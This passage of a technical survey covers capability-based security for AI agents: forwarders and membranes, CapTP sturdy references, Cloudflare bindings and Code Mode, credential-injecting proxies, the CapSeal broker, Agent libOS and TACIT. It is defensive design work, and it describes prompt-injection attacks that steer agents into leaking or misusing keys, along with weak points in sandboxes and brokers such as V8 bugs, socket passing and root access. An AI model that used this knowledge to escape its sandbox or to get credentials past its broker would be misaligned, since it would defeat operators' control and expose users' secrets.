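It was also commonly believed that nobody can take a capability back, which is literally true in most such systems. Once Bob holds a reference, Alice cannot remove it from his slots. She could destroy the object it leads to, but this would cut off everyone else who holds a reference to it too. In KeyKOS, for example, the kernel replaces every key to a destroyed object's storage with an empty one.

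Redell described a more selective method in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. She gives Bob the forwarder, which passes his messages on to Carol, and keeps the switch herself. When Alice turns the switch off, Bob still has his reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes his messages on.

Revoking Bob's access also cuts off anyone he shared it with. Bob never had a reference to Carol, so he could only give his friend Ted the forwarder, and Ted loses access when Bob does. Alice does not need to know that Ted exists. With an API key, the issuer usually cannot cut off Bob without also cutting off Alice, unless Bob had a separate key from the start. A forwarder can also enforce other limits, such as passing on read requests but not delete requests.

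The simple version fails if Carol's replies contain references. Bob might get a direct reference to another object from Carol and keep it after Alice turns off the switch. Miller addresses this with a membrane, which puts a new forwarder around every reference that passes through in either direction and connects all the forwarders to the same switch. Rajunas and colleagues warn that if two parties in KeyKOS can exchange keys freely, nobody can be sure of cutting them off from each other later, so a system that must guarantee revocation should prevent or at least monitor the exchange of keys.

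Forwarders make it harder to find out who has access to what. A security officer who lists everything that holds a reference to Carol will see the forwarder but not Bob. Miller points out that Bob is missing from the list because Alice followed good practice. KeyKOS's designers planned a database that would record the connections between objects and how they changed, but by 1986 they had built only a prototype. An organisation that wants to know which of its agents can reach a customer database would face the same problem, and would need its forwarders to keep their own records.

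### Live and saved references on a network

All of these guarantees depend on a kernel or runtime that both sides trust. Two computers owned by different people share no such kernel or runtime, and the network between them carries only bits. Miller concludes that any channel that carries data between machines that do not trust each other could also carry access. If knowing a secret is all Bob's machine needs to prove its right to something, it can give that right to anyone by sending them the secret.

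E makes remote objects look much like local ones. It groups objects into vats, each of which is roughly a process with its own memory. A reference to an object in another vat actually points to a local stand-in, called a proxy, which sends messages to that object over the network. Each vat has a public and private key pair and is identified by a hash of its public key. Two vats use their keys to set up an encrypted connection and verify each other's identity.

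*What is CapTP, and what does it enable?*, by Lemmer-Webber, explains the protocol that E introduced for references between machines and that several later systems have adapted. Once two machines are connected, a reference they share is just an integer they agree on. The integer has that meaning only on that connection, so a live network reference is a context-bound handle, like a file descriptor.

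Connections break, however, and machines restart. E therefore lets a suitably authorised object ask for a saved reference, which it calls a sturdy reference. This is a string beginning `captp://` that contains three things: the identity of Carol's vat, some network addresses at which to look for it, and a large random number that stands for Carol. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the popular idea that anyone who knows the number of a Swiss bank account can use it. To restore the live reference, Alice's vat does the following:

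1. It contacts a machine at one of the addresses and asks for its public key.
2. It checks that the key matches the identity in the string, and that the machine can prove it has the private half.
3. It sets up an encrypted connection and only then sends the Swiss number.
4. Carol's vat finds the object with that number and connects Alice to it.

The order matters because an impostor at the right address would fail the second step and never receive the Swiss number. The vat's identity protects Alice from a false Carol, and Carol relies on the Swiss number to keep out uninvited callers.

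A Swiss number is practically impossible to guess if it is long enough. One with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who made a trillion guesses a second for ten years would have about one chance in a billion billion of finding a particular number. If the vat had issued a million valid numbers, the chance of finding any of them would still be only about one in a trillion. A real attacker would be far slower, because each guess has to cross a network.

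Cap'n Proto, a system that programs use to call one another over a network, follows the same pattern. Lemmer-Webber describes it as mostly the same protocol, for people who don't know they are using it. According to the documentation for the OCaml version, *Module Capnp_rpc.Sturdy_ref*, a saved reference contains a network address, a way to authenticate the host (such as a fingerprint of its public key), and a way to identify the service and prove permission to use it (such as a Swiss number). The `connect` function turns a saved reference into a live one.

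Networks also weaken revocation. If Alice runs the forwarder on her own machine, she can always turn it off, but all of Bob's messages to Carol have to pass through that machine. Putting the forwarder on Carol's machine is faster, but Miller notes that a network failure could then block Alice's instruction to turn it off, and Bob would keep his access.

### Why saved references can leak, and three remedies

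A saved reference with a Swiss number is a bearer token, because anyone who reads the string can restore the live reference. It may be safer than a typical API key, because it gives access to one object rather than everything in an account. But it is text, so the argument that Alice cannot send Bob a reference as text no longer applies.

*non-bearer/swissNum sturdyrefs* (Lemmer Webber, 2019) explains that an attacker who breaks into a server and sees its stored Swiss numbers can keep using them even if the owner restores the server to its earlier state. The owner can cancel them all, but that also cuts off every legitimate user. The attacker may also have found the server's saved references to other people's machines, which the owner cannot cancel.

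Cap'n Proto lets a program seal a saved reference to a named owner. Sandstorm (2014), the company behind Cap'n Proto, explains in its comments on the interface for saving references that anyone restoring a sealed reference must first prove to its host that they are that owner. A thief who copies a database of sealed references therefore cannot use them. Sandstorm treats this as a second line of defence and advises that the "owner" should usually be whoever runs the machines that store the reference, not each separate program on them.

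Sandstorm also advises against identifying the owner by a public key alone. Someone who can steal stored references can often steal a private key from the same storage, and sealing the references to that key would then not protect them. It is better to seal them to a lasting name, such as a domain name, and keep a separate record of which key currently belongs to it. After a theft, the owner replaces the key and the stolen references stay sealed.

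If an agent's harness were the owner, an outsider could not use a sealed reference that leaked through the model, but code running on the same machine with the harness's authority could. According to Sandstorm, when untrusted code runs on the owner's machines, the sandbox should keep that code from seeing the saved references or using the owner's authority to restore them.

Lemmer Webber proposes giving each saved reference its own key pair instead of a Swiss number. The host keeps the public key. Each time the holder uses the reference, the host sends a fresh random value for the holder to sign, much as in DPoP. A thief who copies the host's records gets only public keys. Frantz, who co-wrote *Security in KeyKOS*, replied that this resembles SPKI, an older system of signed certificates. In SPKI, the holder can pass on access by signing another certificate for the next holder. The certificates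 can be public because nobody can use one without the matching private key.

In the same discussion, Madden suggested two simpler measures. The host can store only a hash of each Swiss number, from which a thief cannot work out the original. Or it can keep a secret key outside the database and use it to compute a code that it adds to each number it hands out, so that a thief cannot use the numbers in the database without their codes. Madden added that this second scheme could be extended into macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions. Both measures protect the host's records but not the holder's copy, which still works for anyone who steals it. An agent's copy is more exposed than the host's records, so key pairs or sealing would help more.

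Signing has a poor record. In *Conundrum*, an online discussion of live references, saved references and certificates, developers recall that the first version of OAuth required applications to sign their requests. Programmers kept getting this wrong even with good libraries, so the second version dropped the requirement and relied on encrypted connections instead. This is one reason bearer tokens are so common. The discussion also raises problems with saved references besides theft. A server has no way to detect whether anyone still has a copy, so it cannot determine when the object can be deleted. An expiry date helps, but someone has to decide whether a person who received the reference second-hand may renew it.

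The simplest remedy is not to save the reference. In Sandstorm, not all capabilities can be saved, and each application's interface defines which ones can. If an object does not support saving, references to it last only as long as the connection, and a stolen disk contains nothing that would restore them. An earlier Hewlett-Packard system, Client Utility, had only live references and used a separate step to set up each connection.

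E's usual practice, a compromise Lemmer Webber admires, is to keep one saved reference into another vat and use it to obtain live references to everything else there. An agent that uses a mailbox, a calendar and forty documents would then need one secret on disk instead of forty-two, and its harness could seal that secret and keep it out of the model's context.

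## Live objects in place of API keys: Cloudflare's bindings and the Endo demonstration

Cloudflare, which runs servers around the world for other companies' websites, sells a product that includes live references. Its customers can run small programs, called Workers, on those servers. According to Cloudflare's *Visibility and Security Model*, the system that Workers use to call one another descends from Cap'n Proto, which in turn descends from E.

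In September 2025 Cloudflare began offering this system for code that AI models write. Kenton Varda, the engineer who created Cap'n Proto, announced it to a mailing list of capability specialists. In *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers*, Varda (2025) argued that capabilities suit AI agents and are much easier to work with than network traffic filters.

### What a binding is

On most platforms, a program that needs a database reads an API key from its environment, the set of named values it receives when it starts. A Cloudflare Worker's environment can also contain live objects, called bindings. A Worker with a binding named `MY_KV` can call `env.MY_KV.get("content")` and receive the stored value without handling an API key.

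In *Why Workers environment variables contain live objects*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Varda (2024) gives reasons unrelated to AI for using bindings instead of API keys. One is that a program with a binding has no key to print in a careless debug message. Chen and colleagues later found that such messages caused most accidental leaks in agent skills.

The binding for KV, Cloudflare's storage service, still wraps a key that encrypts the stored data, but neither the Worker's code nor the customer can read it. Someone who stole the key could not use it directly, because Cloudflare offers no way to upload a raw key. Customers set up a binding by giving the store's public ID, and Cloudflare checks that the store belongs to their account.

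Bindings also prevent a common kind of confused deputy. Suppose a website lets users set a profile picture by entering its web address, and an attacker enters the address of the company's internal login service. An ordinary server inside the company's network might fetch that page and publish it as the attacker's picture. A Worker can reach the login service only through a binding such as `env.AUTH_SERVICE`, so the attacker can't direct it there by entering an address. Varda admits that, because of an early design decision, a Worker placed in front of a customer's own web server can still reach that server by its address.

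### How Code Mode runs a model's code

Code Mode is Cloudflare's method for having an agent write programs instead of making tool calls one at a time. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, present it mainly as a way to make agents more capable. Models have seen far more real code than tool calls. And when an agent makes several tool calls in a row, the model has to read each result just to copy it into the next call, whereas a program can pass the results along itself. Code Mode works as follows:

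1. The harness connects to an MCP server, reads its list of tools and converts the list into an interface in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared data types.
2. The model receives the interface as text, along with a single tool that runs code.
3. The model writes a program that calls the functions in the interface.
4. The harness runs the program in a fresh isolate, a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Inside it, the usual functions for connecting to the internet only produce errors.
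5. The program calls its bindings, which pass each request to a supervisor outside the isolate. The supervisor adds the access token and sends the request to the MCP server.
6. The harness gives the model whatever the program printed, and discards the isolate.

Isolates start within milliseconds and need only a few megabytes each, so the harness can create a new one for every program.

### Following one call

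Cloudflare's *Bindings* gives the example of an agent that may post to one chat room. The developer's own Worker acts as the supervisor. Before it loads the agent's code, it creates a chat-room object with three settings: an API key, the room name `#bot-chat` and the bot name `Robo`. It then places a stub, a stand-in that forwards calls to this object, in the code's environment under the name `CHAT_ROOM`. A message travels like this:

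1. The generated code runs `env.CHAT_ROOM.post("Hello!")`.
2. The runtime forwards the call to the supervisor, where the `post` method actually runs.
3. The method reads the three settings, which the generated code cannot see, and changes the text to `[Robo]: Hello!`.
4. The supervisor sends the text to the chat service with the API key.

The agent cannot post to another room or under another name, so the stub is an identity handle as well as a grant of access. A second agent would get a stub with its own bot name, and the chat log would show which agent had posted.

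The code can list its environment and find the name `CHAT_ROOM`, but printing the stub gives it at most a description of the stand-in object. The API key is not in the isolate, so the code can't get it by printing or converting anything. The printed text can't serve as a reference either, because stubs have no global identifier and a program can obtain a stub only by receiving it.

A developer can still undo this protection. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, the environment may contain ordinary data alongside bindings, so if a developer puts an API key there as a string, the code can print it. A less obvious mistake is to expose the key through a public property. According to Cloudflare's *Remote-procedure call (RPC)*, a program that holds a stub can read the remote object's public properties as well as call its methods. If the chat-room object had a public property that returned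 its key, any code with the stub could read the key.

### Can the AI really not leak a key?

The design prevents AI-written code from leaking keys that stay with the supervisor, provided that the isolate has no security holes and the supervisor never returns a key. Varda and Pai's claim that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys" is too strong because it depends on both conditions.

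Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that separates virtual machines. A one-off program usually runs on the same machine, and even in the same thread, as the Worker that created it. A bug that let the program read memory outside its isolate might therefore expose the supervisor's tokens. Cloudflare installs V8 security fixes within hours and adds a second sandbox around the first. It has also built defences against Spectre, a family of attacks that infer what is in memory from the processor's timing.

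The supervisor could leak a key even if the isolate has no bugs. If a service's error messages repeat the request, including its token, a supervisor that doesn't remove the token might pass it back to the code, which could print it for the model. Some services also create new keys on request. An agent with permission to create one would receive it as ordinary text, which it could then leak.

Developers can also misconfigure network access. If a developer runs generated code directly in Cloudflare's isolates without setting network access, the code inherits the supervisor's access, usually to the whole public internet. Cloudflare's ready-made library has a safer default of no access, according to its documentation, *Codemode*. An open network would not reveal the supervisor's keys, but the code could easily send out everything else it can read.

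Data can still leak when the network is blocked. The attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's MCP server would still work through bindings, because every request in it was valid. Whatever the program prints also reaches the model as text, and the agent can disclose it later.

Code Mode can reduce how much hostile text the model reads. In one of Cloudflare's examples, the user wants a summary of Alice's recent chat messages. The program fetches the last 1,000 messages and returns only Alice's, so the model would read an instruction hidden in one of her messages but not one hidden in anyone else's.

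The Codemode library leaves out any tool that requires a person's approval, because it cannot pause a running program to get that approval. Developers can still offer such tools through ordinary tool calls. If they remove the approval requirement instead, one program could send a hundred emails before anyone looked at the first.

Cloudflare's announcements and documentation for Code Mode report token savings and start-up times, but no test in which anyone tried to extract a key. The claim therefore rests on the design and on Cloudflare's nearly ten years of experience in securing isolates. That experience is some evidence, because customers' programs have shared its servers throughout that time. But Cloudflare describes the Codemode library as experimental and advises caution in production.

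### Passing a binding to another Worker

In 2024 Varda wrote that bindings were "not a complete capability system" because one Worker could not pass a binding to another. Workers can now forward the stubs they receive. Cloudflare calls the forwarding Worker the introducer, which matches Miller's term for the same step in E. Each call on the forwarded stub goes through the introducer to the original object. The connection ends when the Workers involved finish running, and none of them can save it for later, so there is no saved reference to steal.

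Storage bindings need an extra step. To give generated code access to a KV store, a supervisor must wrap the store in its own object and pass a stub for that object. The wrapper in Cloudflare's example has only two methods, `get` and `put`, which add a customer's prefix to every name. If code running for customer 42 requests `settings`, the supervisor looks up `customer-42:settings`, so the code cannot request another customer's entry.

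A program that holds a stub can forward it only to something it can already call. The supervisor controls this by choosing the program's bindings. In the chat-room example, the program can call only the supervisor, so it cannot give the stub to anyone else. This is the access-controlled delegation that Miller and colleagues found in object capabilities but not in keys. However, the program can still act as a proxy for a stranger.

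Varda says one advantage of bindings is that the platform can always list which Workers use a given resource. Wrappers, like forwarders, make that list less informative. The list would include the supervisor, which holds the storage binding, but presumably not the thousands of short-lived programs that use the store through the supervisor.

### Wider release in 2026

In *Code Mode*, a later post than Varda and Pai's, Carey applies the method to Cloudflare's own API, which has more than 2,500 functions. Describing each function to a model as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare's new MCP server offers two tools, `search` and `execute`, which take about 1,000 tokens to describe. The model writes one program to search the list of functions and another to call the ones it needs. Both programs run in isolates that contain no environment variables, and the second gets a `cloudflare.request`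 function that makes authenticated calls.

This binding is much broader than the chat room's, whose `post` method does only one thing. `cloudflare.request` accepts any address in the API, so the limits have to come from the token's permissions. When a user connects an agent, Cloudflare asks which permissions to grant and issues a token restricted to those. For automated jobs, the server also accepts an ordinary API token sent as a bearer token. The generated code doesn't receive that token, but whoever set up the job has to store it somewhere.

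In March 2026 Cloudflare opened the underlying isolate service, Dynamic Workers, in beta to all paying customers. Since late May it has charged $0.002 a day for each Dynamic Worker beyond the first 1,000 a month. A company that ran 100,000 one-off programs in a month would pay about $198, plus charges for requests and processor time. Varda and colleagues consider this negligible next to the cost of having a model write the code.

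Developers can avoid some of the charge by giving a Dynamic Worker an ID and reusing it, but this creates a new risk of mixing up identities. Cloudflare may answer a request with an isolate it has already loaded under the same ID, and that isolate keeps the environment it was loaded with. If a developer used one ID for Alice's and Bob's copies of a program, Bob's request might run with Alice's bindings. Cloudflare therefore advises computing the ID from both the code and its configuration.

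### Adding credentials on the way out

Coding agents such as Claude Code often need a full Linux system with a command line, which an isolate does not provide. Cloudflare sells Sandboxes for this purpose, and InfoQ (2026) reports that they became generally available in April 2026. Existing command-line programs expect to make web requests, not to call bindings. Cloudflare therefore lets the developer add the credential after the request has left the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives the example of a private code server:

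1. A program in the sandbox sends a request to `my-internal-vcs.dev` without any credential.
2. A proxy on the same machine, but outside the sandbox, intercepts the request.
3. The proxy uses the sandbox's ID to look up the right key, and adds the key to the request.
4. The proxy sends the request on to the code server.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt a request before changing it. Cloudflare creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox, and the sandbox accepts that authority's certificates as proof of a website's identity. This lets the proxy impersonate any site the sandbox contacts. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox.

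Access therefore depends on where a request comes from. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) points out that the sandbox never sees the secret, and that the same request from anywhere else would arrive without a credential. Cloudflare compares this with giving each agent an identity token to exchange for short-lived access. Many services do not accept such tokens, but the proxy works with any service that takes a key in a web request. SecurityBrief UK describes the same technique in a service for running Claude agents on Cloudflare.

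The drawback is that ambient authority returns. Every program in the sandbox, including a malicious package the agent has just installed, can make authenticated requests to the code server just by using its address. A worm like Shai-Hulud might still publish infected packages from a sandbox whose proxy added an npm token. A developer can shorten the exposure by changing the rules as work proceeds. In Cloudflare's example, the sandbox can reach GitHub and npm while it downloads a project and its packages, and then loses all web access.

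Varda and colleagues prefer bindings unless existing software requires web requests. A proxy in front of a large API has to parse every request in enough detail to determine whether to allow it, and many parts of a request might matter. With a binding, the developer writes only the functions that the agent should have.

### The Endo Familiar

A Cloudflare supervisor usually decides what a program can reach before the program starts. Endo, an open-source project that applies object-capability rules to JavaScript, grants access more gradually in a demonstration of its Familiar. The agent starts with a single reference. When a task requires files, it receives a mount of one directory, which is a reference to that directory and its contents but not the rest of the disk. On Hacker News, the project's technical lead, Kris Kowal, describes the Familiar as a new kind of user agent for safely managing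 and extending what bots and apps can do.

In Miller's terms, the chat-room stub is an endowment and the mount is an introduction. Cloudflare's system also allows introductions, since a supervisor can pass a stub to a running program as an argument. Granting access during a task suits agents, because it is hard to predict what the task will require. An assistant asked to fix one program doesn't need the folder with its user's tax returns. But someone has to decide on each grant, and a person who faces many decisions may start approving them all, as Invariant Labs observed with Claude Desktop.

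A mount, like a file descriptor, does not protect the contents it gives access to, so an API key in one of the project's configuration files would first have to move to a supervisor or proxy.

Another commenter warns that agents may pass capabilities to one another, and advises designers to assume that every agent in a network will eventually hold every capability granted to any of them. Designers should therefore build in revocation from the start. Revocation matters less for Cloudflare's one-off programs, whose forwarded stubs stop working when the run ends, but an agent that keeps a directory for weeks needs something like Redell's forwarder.

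## A broker that keeps the secret: CapSeal

Cloudflare's proxy adds a key to any permitted request that a sandbox sends to the right address. It is a broker: a trusted process that holds the secret and performs approved actions for the agent. CapSeal, which Jin, Guo and Cheung published in April 2026, is a stricter broker that runs on the same computer as the agent. The agent must declare an action in advance, and the broker adds the key only to requests that match the declaration.

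### The broker pattern

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a basic broker for a set of healthcare agents. An audit had found the agents' keys in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The broker runs beside each agent in a second container (an isolated environment with its own files) and holds all the agent's keys. To query a Claude model, the agent sends a web request without a key to port 8443 on its own machine. The broker adds the Anthropic API key, forwards the request and returns the reply. It also limits how often the agent can call, which services it can reach and how much it can send. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use the broker but can't read the keys.

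Some companies now build brokers for their own use. Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, describes one at TRM Labs and argues that sandboxes and network filters don't help once an agent can read an API key. This slightly overstates the problem, since a good filter still limits how a key can leak. But many agents have no such protection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that agent software still lacks standard practices for handling secrets.

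The idea of letting a program use a key without reading it predates CapSeal. Amazon and HashiCorp, for example, sell services that encrypt or sign data for a program and never hand over the key. Jin and colleagues point out that these services assume the program making the request is trustworthy. An agent isn't trustworthy if it may follow a stranger's instructions, so its broker also has to limit what the agent can request.

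### What CapSeal trusts

CapSeal's threat model treats the agent as an adversary because prompt injection or a malicious tool may steer it into revealing a secret or using one where it shouldn't. The trusted parts are the operating system and the broker. The broker includes the store of secrets, the policy rules, the log and two executors, one that sends web requests and one that runs commands on remote computers. The prototype is written in Rust, and agents reach it through a small set of MCP tools.

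The same broker issues handles and checks them each time the agent uses them. Jin and colleagues argue that this leaves no way to reach a secret without passing the checks. But anyone who takes over the broker gets access to every secret it holds.

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposes separating the part that decides on access from the part that delivers credentials. The agent does receive credentials, but they are narrow and short-lived. The proposal is an individual draft with no standing as an internet standard, and it was due to expire in September 2026.

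CapSeal has five operations:

- `register` opens a session for the calling process.
- `req_cap` requests a capability for one kind of action and returns a handle if the policy allows it.
- `invoke` uses a handle to perform the action.
- `revoke` ends a capability early.
- `audit.prove` produces evidence that nobody has altered the log of past actions.

The evidence comes from a cryptographic chain that links the log's records, so changing an old record breaks the links after it. This reveals edits to the log file, but someone who controls the broker could build a whole new chain. The usual protection is to publish the latest link where the broker's owner cannot change it, but the prototype does not do this yet.

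### One HTTP request from start to finish

Suppose a user wants an agent to file bug reports with an issue tracker at `api.tracker.example`, which requires an API key. The key is already in the broker's store.

1. The agent's software calls `register`. The broker gets the caller's identity from the operating system and opens a session for that process.
2. The software calls `req_cap` and declares the action: `POST` requests to `api.tracker.example`, at the path `/v1/issues`, with a body that contains two text fields, `title` and `description`. This description of the body is called a schema.
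3. The broker applies its policy, which can allow the request, refuse it or demand further approval. If the policy rules are on a separate server that does not answer in time, the broker refuses.
4. If the policy allows the action, the broker returns a handle, say `cap_7f3a`, with an expiry time and a quota of perhaps 20 calls.
5. The model writes a bug report. The software calls `invoke` with the handle, the request and some values that mark the call as new.
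6. The broker checks the session, the handle and those values.
7. The HTTP executor compares the method, host, path, headers, size and body of the request with what the capability permits.
8. If everything matches, the executor adds the API key to the request and sends it to the tracker.
9. The broker logs the action and returns the tracker's response.

An injected instruction to send the same report to `attacker.example` and a `DELETE` request to the tracker would both fail at step 7, before the executor added the key. Cloudflare's chat-room object imposes similar limits through a function that a developer writes for each permitted action, whereas CapSeal's executor checks requests against a declaration. The schema constrains only the form of a report, so a hijacked agent could still file a false one.

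### Why a copied handle is useless elsewhere

The handle `cap_7f3a` is text that passes through the model context, so the agent might print it in a log or paste it into a public comment. It is therefore a context-bound handle, like a file descriptor number, and is safe to leak only if the broker can recognise the process it belongs to.

This is possible because the kernel records who is at each end when one program connects to another over a Unix socket. Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)* describes a function that servers commonly use to read the caller's user and group from this record. The caller can change the answer only by running under a different account. CapSeal needs more than the user, because a malicious package that the agent installs usually runs as the same user as the agent. Linux can also report the process ID, which distinguishes the two.

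Someone on another computer who finds the handle cannot connect to the socket. Another program on the agent's computer might be able to connect, but it would be a different process and would not have the agent's session.

The broker also has to reject copies of whole requests. Each call must carry a recent timestamp, a sequence number higher than the last one, and a nonce, which is a value the session has never used before. The capability must also have some of its quota left. If an attacker records the agent's seventh call and sends it again, the broker refuses it because it has already accepted number 7 with that nonce. The attacker could change the number to 8 and invent a new nonce, but the call would still have to come from the agent's process.

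Code that has taken over that process passes all these checks. It can also lend its access to others, because the kernel records the caller's identity when it connects. If the process then passes its open socket to a second process in an SCM_RIGHTS message, the connection still carries the first process's identity. Any broker that identifies its callers only when they connect has this weakness. A hijacked process could also act as a proxy for others, so the weakness matters less than it may seem.

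### Why the broker runs SSH commands itself

Programmers use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to other computers and run commands there. The user's computer signs some data with a private key to log in. OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, includes `ssh-agent`, a program unrelated to AI agents that holds private keys and signs data for other programs without revealing the keys to them. A feature called agent forwarding lets programs on a remote computer request these signatures too, once the user has logged in there.

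An AI agent needs more from a broker than a signing service of this kind. Damien Miller explains in *SSH agent restriction* that attackers often exploit such a service. If a user forwards `ssh-agent` to a computer that an attacker controls, the attacker can use the keys to log in anywhere that accepts them. Users can require a pop-up confirmation for every signature, but few do, and the pop-up did not show which computer the signature was for.

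OpenSSH 8.9 therefore let users limit where each key works. In one of Damien Miller's examples, a key can be used to log in to `cetus.example.org` only as the user `perseus`. The program can enforce this because the data it signs includes the user name and the identity of the destination. Its check on which computers a request has passed through is less reliable, because it depends on honest SSH software at each step.

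These limits cover the destination and the user but not the command. The SSH client sends commands after it has logged in, over an encrypted connection that doesn't pass through `ssh-agent`. An AI agent with access to a signing service could therefore get one permitted signature and then do anything `perseus` is allowed to do, such as delete all of that user's files.

With CapSeal, the agent requests a command, and the broker logs in and runs it rather than giving the agent a signing service. Before the command runs, the SSH executor checks the host and user against allowlists, verifies the host's key, and compares the command with a template that limits its arguments. A template might let the agent read the last lines of a log file but not write to it. The executor also limits how much output it returns.

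CapSeal's design makes it less compatible with existing tools. Git and many other tools open their own SSH connections and expect to find `ssh-agent`, so developers who rely on agent forwarding would have to change how they work. Jin and colleagues accept this because an `ssh-agent` socket signs for any program that can reach it, which is a form of ambient authority.

### What the experiment found

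Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent direct access to the secret. Scripts ran six scenarios with fixed prompts, three for HTTP and three for SSH. For each protocol, the agent was given a legitimate task in one scenario, prompted to reveal the key in another, and prompted to use the key in a way it wasn't permitted to in the third, such as sending a request to the wrong host or running a forbidden command.

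Both baselines leaked the HTTP key in every trial, while CapSeal leaked it in none. No system leaked an SSH key or used an HTTP or SSH credential outside its permission, and all of them completed every legitimate task.

So the tests show an advantage for CapSeal only in HTTP key leakage. Its checks on hosts, paths and commands remain largely untested, because an attack that never succeeds against an unprotected system can't show whether a protection works. The HTTP result is unsurprising, since an agent that never receives a key can't print it. It is mainly useful as a check that the prototype doesn't return the key by accident.

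The number of trials can be worked out from the results. For unauthorised use, Jin and colleagues report a rate of zero with a 95% Wilson interval from 0 to 0.037. A Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* for which the observed rate is within *z* standard errors, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no events in *n* trials, the observed rate is 0 and the condition is:

*p*² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

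Dividing by *p* and rearranging gives an upper limit of *z*² / (*n* + *z*²). Since *z*² is about 3.84, a limit of 0.037 means *n* is about 100. The interval for legitimate tasks, from 0.963 to 1, gives the same *n*.

If these had been 100 independent attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.7%. But each scenario used a fixed prompt, so the trials were closer to one attack repeated 100 times. They provide little evidence of how well CapSeal would resist an attacker who tries something else.

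Jin and colleagues also measured how much time the broker adds, using 500 timed requests for each system and protocol. These are the medians in milliseconds:

| System | HTTP | SSH |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access, no checks | 0.160 | 7.470 |
| CapSeal | 0.309 | 7.678 |
| CaMeL-style checks | 0.392 | 7.795 |
| ClawKeeper-style checks | 0.896 | 8.421 |

CapSeal's broker adds about 0.15 milliseconds to an HTTP request. This nearly doubled the request time in the test because the server was on the same machine and answered almost at once, but nobody would notice it in a request that crosses the internet. For SSH, the broker adds about 0.2 milliseconds to each command sent over an open connection. The measurements exclude login time.

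The last two rows show results for simplified versions of CaMeL and ClawKeeper, which Jin and colleagues wrote from public descriptions and ran without a language model. CaMeL works out an agent's plan from the user's request alone and checks each tool call against a policy. ClawKeeper is a set of protections for an agent called OpenClaw. Because the versions tested were simplified, CapSeal's lead over them is weak evidence about the original systems, which also do different jobs from CapSeal.

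The evidence that a broker can keep a key to its intended destination is somewhat better. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports 16 checks on Corvic's vault, all with the expected result. After an authenticated call to GitHub succeeded, code in the same sandbox contacted websites that repeat whatever they receive, and no key appeared in their replies. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication. The successful GitHub call matters because a sandbox with no working network connection would also have leaked nothing.

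In another experiment, the vault put the key for FRED, an economic database, in the request header. FRED requires the key in the web address, so it rejected the call. No secret leaked, but a broker has to be set up correctly for each service. Corvic did not test redirects, in which a website tells the caller to repeat its request at a different address. A poorly designed broker might follow the redirect and send the key to the new address.

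The study calls a vault "necessary rather than sufficient". It scores each threat's priority out of 25 and estimates that a vault reduces the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

### Root access, a single machine and trust in the operator

CapSeal does not protect against an attacker with root access (full administrator rights on the computer). Such an attacker can read the broker's memory, replace its program or change what the operating system reports about callers. This matters in practice for coding agents, because some developers let them run commands as administrator. Jin and colleagues suggest that special hardware could protect the keys even from such an attacker, but the prototype does not use any.

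The design also assumes a single machine. The kernel can identify a process at the other end of a local socket, but not one on another computer. If a company ran its agents and its broker in different data centres, the agents would have to prove their identity in some other way, probably with cryptographic keys, which would then need protecting too.

A company that rents a broker also has to trust whoever operates it. *Operator-Blind Secret Mediation for AI Agents* (2026), a follow-up to CapSeal, tries to remove this requirement by splitting the broker in two. The customer runs a small gateway, and the operator runs the rest. The operator stores the customer's master secret only in encrypted form, and uses fully homomorphic encryption to compute what each request needs without decrypting the secret. The paper proves that the operator learns nothing about the secret as long as the encryption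 is secure.

The encrypted step takes about 9 seconds per request, roughly 17 million times as long as the same step without encryption, which takes about half a microsecond. An agent that makes a hundred calls during a task would spend 15 minutes waiting. The 9-second figure is provisional because the prototype uses an insecure stand-in for one of the cryptographic functions.

### Agent libOS

CapSeal controls web requests and SSH commands but not what an agent does with files on its own computer. Agent libOS, a research system first described in June 2026, covers more of the agent's actions by putting capability checks in the runtime that carries out its tool calls. An agent may have a tool for writing files, but on each call the runtime checks whether that agent has a capability to write to that path. An agent that starts a second agent does not automatically pass on its own write access.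 In scripted tests of a later version, the runtime performed no unauthorised actions in 33 tasks, while a simple wrapper that ran whatever tool the script called passed the safety check in only 13. All 12 runs with a real model were also safe, though that is a small number. Like CapSeal, Agent libOS keeps the credentials for remote services in settings that the model cannot change. But it runs as an ordinary Python program under the user's account, so any program that it lets an agent start has the user's ambient authority and can read any keys in the user's files. CapSeal's broker is a separate process that can run under its own account, so that such a program cannot read its keys.

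## Grants tracked by a compiler: TACIT

TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) checks an agent's code before any of it runs, whereas CapSeal and Agent libOS check an agent's actions as it performs them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT as a "safety harness" built on Scala 3, the current version of the programming language Odersky created.

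In TACIT, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode, the agent writes a program instead of making tool calls one at a time. Cloudflare's isolate controls which live objects the program receives. TACIT's compiler also controls where each of them can go in the program, and it can require that a particular function use none of them.

TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to it. It handles each piece of code as follows:

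1. The agent sends some Scala code as the argument of a tool call.
2. The Scala compiler checks the code. If it finds an error, TACIT runs nothing and returns the error message, and the agent can try again.
3. If the code passes, TACIT runs it in a session that can keep variables from earlier calls.
4. The code reaches files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's own library.
5. TACIT returns the output to the agent.

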